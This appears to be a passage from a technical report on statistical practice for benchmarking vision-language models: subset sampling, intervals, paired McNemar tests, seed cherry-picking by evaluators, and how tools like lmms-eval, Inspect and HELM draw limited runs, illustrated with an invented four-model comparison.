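A rule based on stored answers assumes that new models will behave like the old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests this on seven text datasets by choosing questions using models from the bottom 50% or 70%, then evaluating the top 30%. Random sampling beat every selection method except one, and random sampling's 95% intervals overlapped with that method's on all four measures. When the old and new models were alike, random sampling did significantly worse than the best methods.

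This matters for multimodal sets because they depend on answers from small groups of models. M3IRT used 24 models, and *DatBench* used 27, most of them with 10 billion parameters or fewer. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) presents PRIMEBench, a newer set built by selecting both whole benchmarks and single instances. It checks the choice of benchmarks on 231 models but the choice of instances on only 30. Farthest point sampling doesn't depend on a group of models because it doesn't use model answers.

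Publishing a fixed set removes the visible variation between seeds, but the scores still depend on which instances are in it. Farthest point sampling and LMMs-Eval Lite start from a random instance, so a different start can produce a different set. An evaluator can measure this effect by rerunning the rule from many starts and comparing the models' scores. This comparison doesn't measure how much scores would change with new instances from the same source. The usual standard error doesn't strictly apply either, because it assumes the instances were drawn at random.

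### When to use each method

Simple random sampling is a good default for a batch of a few hundred instances or more from one benchmark. It needs no stored answers, its standard error is easy to calculate, and it doesn't assume that new models resemble old ones. For models with similar scores, a larger random batch usually helps more than a more elaborate rule.

Stratified sampling is better than simple random sampling when the pool combines several benchmarks or categories, especially if they differ greatly in size. The evaluator should match the weights to the intended score. If every benchmark counts equally, for example, the evaluator can draw the same number of instances from each. Within a single benchmark, the gain is usually small.

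Rule-based selection makes the most sense with fewer than about 100 instances and when only large score gaps matter, such as when checking successive versions of the same model during training. Before using a rule on new models, an evaluator should test it on the newest and strongest models available, without using their answers to choose the instances. The test should compare the rule with stratified random draws of the same size, repeated with many seeds.

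Evaluators can also use rules to remove bad questions before sampling. *DatBench* found that models could answer over 70% of the questions in VQA-v2, an older image benchmark, without seeing the image. It also discarded up to 42% of one driving dataset because of wrong labels, ambiguous questions or unreadable images. Afterwards, an evaluator can still draw the batch at random and use the usual standard error, which applies to the cleaned pool.

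## Reporting variance before publishing a ranking

A correctly calculated interval can still mislead readers if the evaluator chose the batch after seeing the scores or didn't explain what "±" stands for. The evaluator can easily avoid both problems by making a few decisions before the first run and writing them down.

### The order of the steps

1. Decide which pool to use, and whether the ranking is about that pool or about new instances of the same kind.
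2. Set the batch size from the smallest gap that would matter to readers. Anthropic recommends a power calculation for this, which may show that a benchmark is too small to be worth running on a particular pair of models.
3. Choose the sampling seed, draw the batch and save the dated list of instances. Decide now how to score refusals and unreadable answers.
4. Run every model on that list with the same prompts and image files.
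5. Store each model's raw answer and result for every instance, with a label for the image or video.
6. Compute an interval for each score and a paired difference for each pair of models.
7. Test every pair, correct for the number of tests, and resample the instances to see how often the order changes.
8. Publish models as tied if the tests can't separate them.

Even with a fixed seed, an evaluator can choose the batch by its result if the batch size can still change. For example, they could check the scores after every 100 instances and stop when a favoured model is ahead.

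Raw answers are worth keeping because scoring methods change. Many tasks in LMMs-Eval use an OpenAI model to grade open-ended answers, and OpenAI has already shut down some of those models. With the raw answers, an evaluator can regrade old and new models with the same replacement. The file format also matters because a cell in an .xlsx spreadsheet holds at most 32,767 characters, according to VLMEvalKit's *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models*. Saving a longer answer there can cut off the end, where reasoning models usually give their final answer.

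### What the report should state

The right-hand column below gives the entries for an invented comparison of four models. Alder is closed-source, and Birch, Cedar and Elm have downloadable weights.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Accuracy on new questions of the same kind |
| Pool | 5,000 multiple-choice questions, each about a different image |
| Batch | 1,000 questions, the same for all four models |
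| Drawing method | Simple random draw without replacement |
| Sampling seed | 314, fixed on 2 November 2026 before any run; no other seeds tried |
| Overlap between batches | None, because there is only one batch |
| Decoding | One answer per question, temperature 0, at most 4,096 tokens; decoding seed 0 for the open models, not available for Alder |
| Images | Original PNG files, not resized by the evaluator |
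| Model versions and dates | Alder's version of 15 October 2026; exact weight files for the others; all runs on 3–4 November |
| Scoring | Match on the option letter; 12 unreadable answers counted as wrong |
| Unit of resampling | The image |
| Meaning of "±" | Half the width of a 95% interval |

If the evaluator had drawn several batches, readers could tell from the overlap entry whether the spread of scores across batches applies to the pool or to new instances. The resampling entry would show whether the intervals account for any questions that share an image.

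### From four ranks to a leader, a tie and a last place

Without any of this information, the leaderboard would show Alder first with 78.4%, Birch second with 72.1%, Cedar third with 71.3% and Elm fourth with 64.0%. The stored results make it possible to count, for each pair, the questions that only one of the two models got right:

| Pair | Only the first was right | Only the second was right | Gap (points) | Exact p-value |
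|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder–Birch | 119 | 56 | 6.3 ± 2.6 | below 0.00001 |
| Alder–Cedar | 126 | 55 | 7.1 ± 2.6 | below 0.00001 |
| Alder–Elm | 193 | 49 | 14.4 ± 2.9 | below 0.00001 |
| Birch–Cedar | 92 | 84 | 0.8 ± 2.6 | 0.60 |
| Birch–Elm | 150 | 69 | 8.1 ± 2.9 | below 0.00001 |
| Cedar–Elm | 144 | 71 | 7.3 ± 2.8 | below 0.00001 |

The gaps and their intervals come from the paired formula, and the p-values from McNemar's exact test. With six tests, the strictest Holm limit is 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Five of the p-values are far below it. The sixth, for Birch and Cedar, is far above its own limit of 0.05. The published ranking is therefore:

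| Rank | Model | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | 78.4% | 75.7–80.8% |
| 2–3 | Birch | 72.1% | 69.2–74.8% |
| 2–3 | Cedar | 71.3% | 68.4–74.0% |
| 4 | Elm | 64.0% | 61.0–66.9% |

Resampling the 1,000 images leads to the same conclusion. Alder stays first and Elm last in almost every resample. Birch scores higher than Cedar in about 71% of resamples, lower in 26% and the same in 3%.

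Birch and Cedar are tied, but one may still be better than the other, because the interval for their gap runs from a 1.8-point lead for Cedar to a 3.4-point lead for Birch. The two models disagree on 17.6% of the questions, and at that rate a batch of 1,000 has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3.7 points. Detecting a true gap of 0.8 points with the same probability would take about 21,600 questions, more than four times the pool. The report should give the interval so that readers can see which differences remain possible.

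If readers only wanted to know which of the two models scores higher on this pool, the evaluator could run both on the other 4,000 questions. That would take 8,000 more answers and would determine their order, apart from any decoding randomness.

### Picking the seed that gives the right winner

None of these calculations protects against an evaluator who tries several seeds and publishes one. Suppose two models are equally good and disagree on 20% of instances, and the evaluator draws batches of 100 from a very large pool. Under the normal approximation, a favoured model can benefit as follows:

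| Seeds tried | Average lead in its best batch (points) | Chance of at least one significant win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 12% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 11 | 92% |

The published p-value would be correct for the chosen batch, and anyone who repeated the run with the same seed would get the same result. But leaving the other batches unreported would mislead readers.

Swapping two nearly tied models is even easier. If Birch leads Cedar by 0.8 points on the full pool of 5,000, Cedar will still come out ahead in about 24% of batches of 1,000. Someone who wanted Cedar in second place and tried five seeds would have about a three in four chance of finding at least one batch that put it there.

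Feng and colleagues warn that someone could choose a split of the data and a marker style together to favour a particular model. With the 16 marker styles they tested and 20 seeds, there would be 320 versions of the same test to choose from. Their published example seems to change only the marker. It uses BLINK's relative-depth questions, apparently 85 of them:

| Marker | InternVL3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
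|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.47% (joint 4th) | 77.65% (joint 2nd) |
| Larger label | 77.65% (joint 3rd) | 76.47% (5th) |
| Square instead of circle | 63.53% (8th) | 84.71% (2nd) |

Enlarging the label puts InternVL, the small open model, above Gemini. (The square marker has the opposite effect, although the paper's introduction credits it with this reversal.) Of the 85 questions, InternVL gets one more right than before and Gemini gets one fewer. InternVL then leads by one question, which is no evidence that it is better with large labels, but a leaderboard that prints only ranks would show it two places above Gemini.

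The square marker has a much larger effect. InternVL gets 11 fewer questions right and Gemini gets six more, so Gemini's lead grows from one question to 18. It would have been easier to choose a marker that made InternVL look bad than one that made it look good.

An evaluator can rule out this kind of selection by publishing the seed, the instance list and the marker style before running any model. If the questions must stay secret, publishing a cryptographic hash of the list is enough, because the evaluator can later show that the list matches it. An evaluator who has already tried several seeds should publish all of them, or merge the batches and remove the duplicates. If results are stored for the whole pool, readers can draw other batches and check whether the published one was unusually favorable to the winner.

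### Feng and colleagues' advice

For tasks with markers, Feng and colleagues recommend specifying a default marker style and, where possible, averaging results over a few styles. They ask benchmark creators to release the unmarked images with the marker coordinates, so others can draw the markers differently. They also recommend larger pools of test instances from the same sources, which reduce the effect of which instances are chosen but not the effect of a marker style that suits one model.

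Some of their advice concerns settings that readers rarely see, such as image compression, input resolution and numerical precision. They ran nine models at four levels of JPEG compression with the same prompts and instances. The ranking changed considerably on BLINK's relative-depth task, but only one pair changed places on MME, probably in part because BLINK has few questions. With BLINK's default marker, two questions separate second place from sixth, so a few changed answers can reorder much of the list. Fixing and reporting the compression level takes no extra effort.

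They also propose putting models with opaque internals in a separate comparison group. An evaluator can't check how a provider resizes or compresses the images it receives, or whether it changes numerical precision between runs. In the invented report, Alder would move to its own table, leaving Birch and Cedar tied for first among the open models and Elm third.

The separation makes sense when the research question is about the models themselves, such as whether one architecture perceives depth better than another. It is less helpful to someone choosing a product, because they will use Alder with the same hidden processing. One solution is to publish the open group's results separately and keep the full ranking, labelled as a comparison of services and models as they worked on the stated dates.

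Feng and colleagues recommend using Wilson or bootstrap intervals and checking whether rankings stay stable across markers, splits or seeds. They would call models tied when their intervals overlap substantially. This rule is reasonable for readers who have only the published scores, but an evaluator who has the results for each instance should use the paired test instead.

### What the tools do when asked for a subset

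When an evaluator asks for 100 instances, several common tools take the first 100 in the file rather than a random sample. The lmms-eval *User Guide* describes `--limit` this way, and EvalScope, another evaluation framework, has an option that does the same. Inspect leaves shuffling off by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval*. The *Tutorial* for HELM, Stanford University's evaluation framework, describes a random order instead. The *Quickstart* for VLMEvalKit, a toolkit from Duan and colleagues, lists no argument for choosing a subset, but NVIDIA's packaged version turns a sample limit into an option called `--first-n`.

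| Tool | Instances in a limited run | Seed for choosing them | Error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| lmms-eval | First N, or first N% | None documented | Score ± 1.96 standard errors, according to the version 0.6 notes |
| VLMEvalKit | First N in NVIDIA's version | None documented | None mentioned in the *Quickstart* |
| Inspect | First N or a chosen range, unless shuffled | Optional | Standard error from most scorers |
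| HELM | Random N | None mentioned in the tutorial | None mentioned in the tutorial |

Using the first instances in a file makes a run repeatable, but they may not represent the whole pool. If the file is sorted by subject, the first 100 questions might all be about chemistry. The usual standard error doesn't account for this problem.

The lmms-eval guide doesn't describe the `--seed` option as choosing instances, so running `--limit 100` with five seeds will probably test the same 100 instances five times. At temperature 0, the scores would barely differ, and someone could mistake that for stability across different samples of instances.

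In Inspect, `--sample-shuffle 314 --limit 1000` draws 1,000 random instances with a recorded seed, while `--seed` separately controls decoding for the providers that support it. For lmms-eval, the evaluator can shuffle the pool outside the tool, save the chosen rows as a new dataset and load it as a custom task. HELM saves every request and response, so an evaluator can check that all the models received the same instances. This check is worth doing for limited runs, including those that follow HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, whose example script sets a maximum of 1,000 instances.

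The printed error estimates also need checking. A sample table in the lmms-eval *User Guide* includes "50.00 ± 50.00" and "2500.00 ± 2500.00" without explaining the "±". The version 0.6 notes define it as 1.96 standard errors, about twice the one standard error that Inspect usually reports.

For right-or-wrong scores, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval, but the evaluator has to request it. The evaluator also has to request clustering. In lmms-eval, the `cluster_key` setting specifies the field that identifies the shared video or image, and Inspect's standard error accepts a similar setting.

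### Which steps cost money

Most of the procedure doesn't need repeated evaluations, so the usual objection that they are too expensive applies to little of it. The invented comparison requires 4,000 answers, 1,000 from each model, as would a ranking alone on the same batch. The intervals, paired tests, Holm correction and resampling use the stored results and take seconds on an ordinary computer. Fixing the seed in advance and publishing a tie don't require extra model calls either.

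Readers may also be able to do the analysis for other people's published rankings. VLMEvalKit links to public evaluation records for its leaderboard. If such records include each model's result on each instance, anyone can count the disagreements without running a model.

Some steps do require more answers:

| Step | Extra answers for the four models |
|---|---|
| Rerun 200 questions to estimate decoding randomness | 800 |
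| Double the batch to 2,000 questions | 4,000 |
| Test the same batch with two more marker styles | 8,000 |
| Run the rest of the pool | 16,000 |

The evaluator should choose among these based on what is still uncertain. If the models answer consistently at temperature 0, rerunning the same questions would do little to show whether Birch or Cedar would score higher on new ones. Doubling the batch would narrow the interval for their gap from ±2.6 to about ±1.8 points.

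An evaluator who needs only the average over marker styles can randomly assign one of the three styles to each question before any run and show every model the same marked image. The score then estimates that average without requiring more than the original 4,000 answers. Results for each separate style are only rough, since each style appears on about 333 questions.

Stored answers can also reduce the computation needed for a larger batch. LMMs-Eval reuses an earlier answer when the input, settings and code version are unchanged, so expanding a batch from 1,000 to 2,000 questions requires each model to answer only the 1,000 new ones. The evaluator has to turn this reuse off to measure decoding randomness. Otherwise, the second run will return the stored answers from the first, and the model will appear perfectly consistent.
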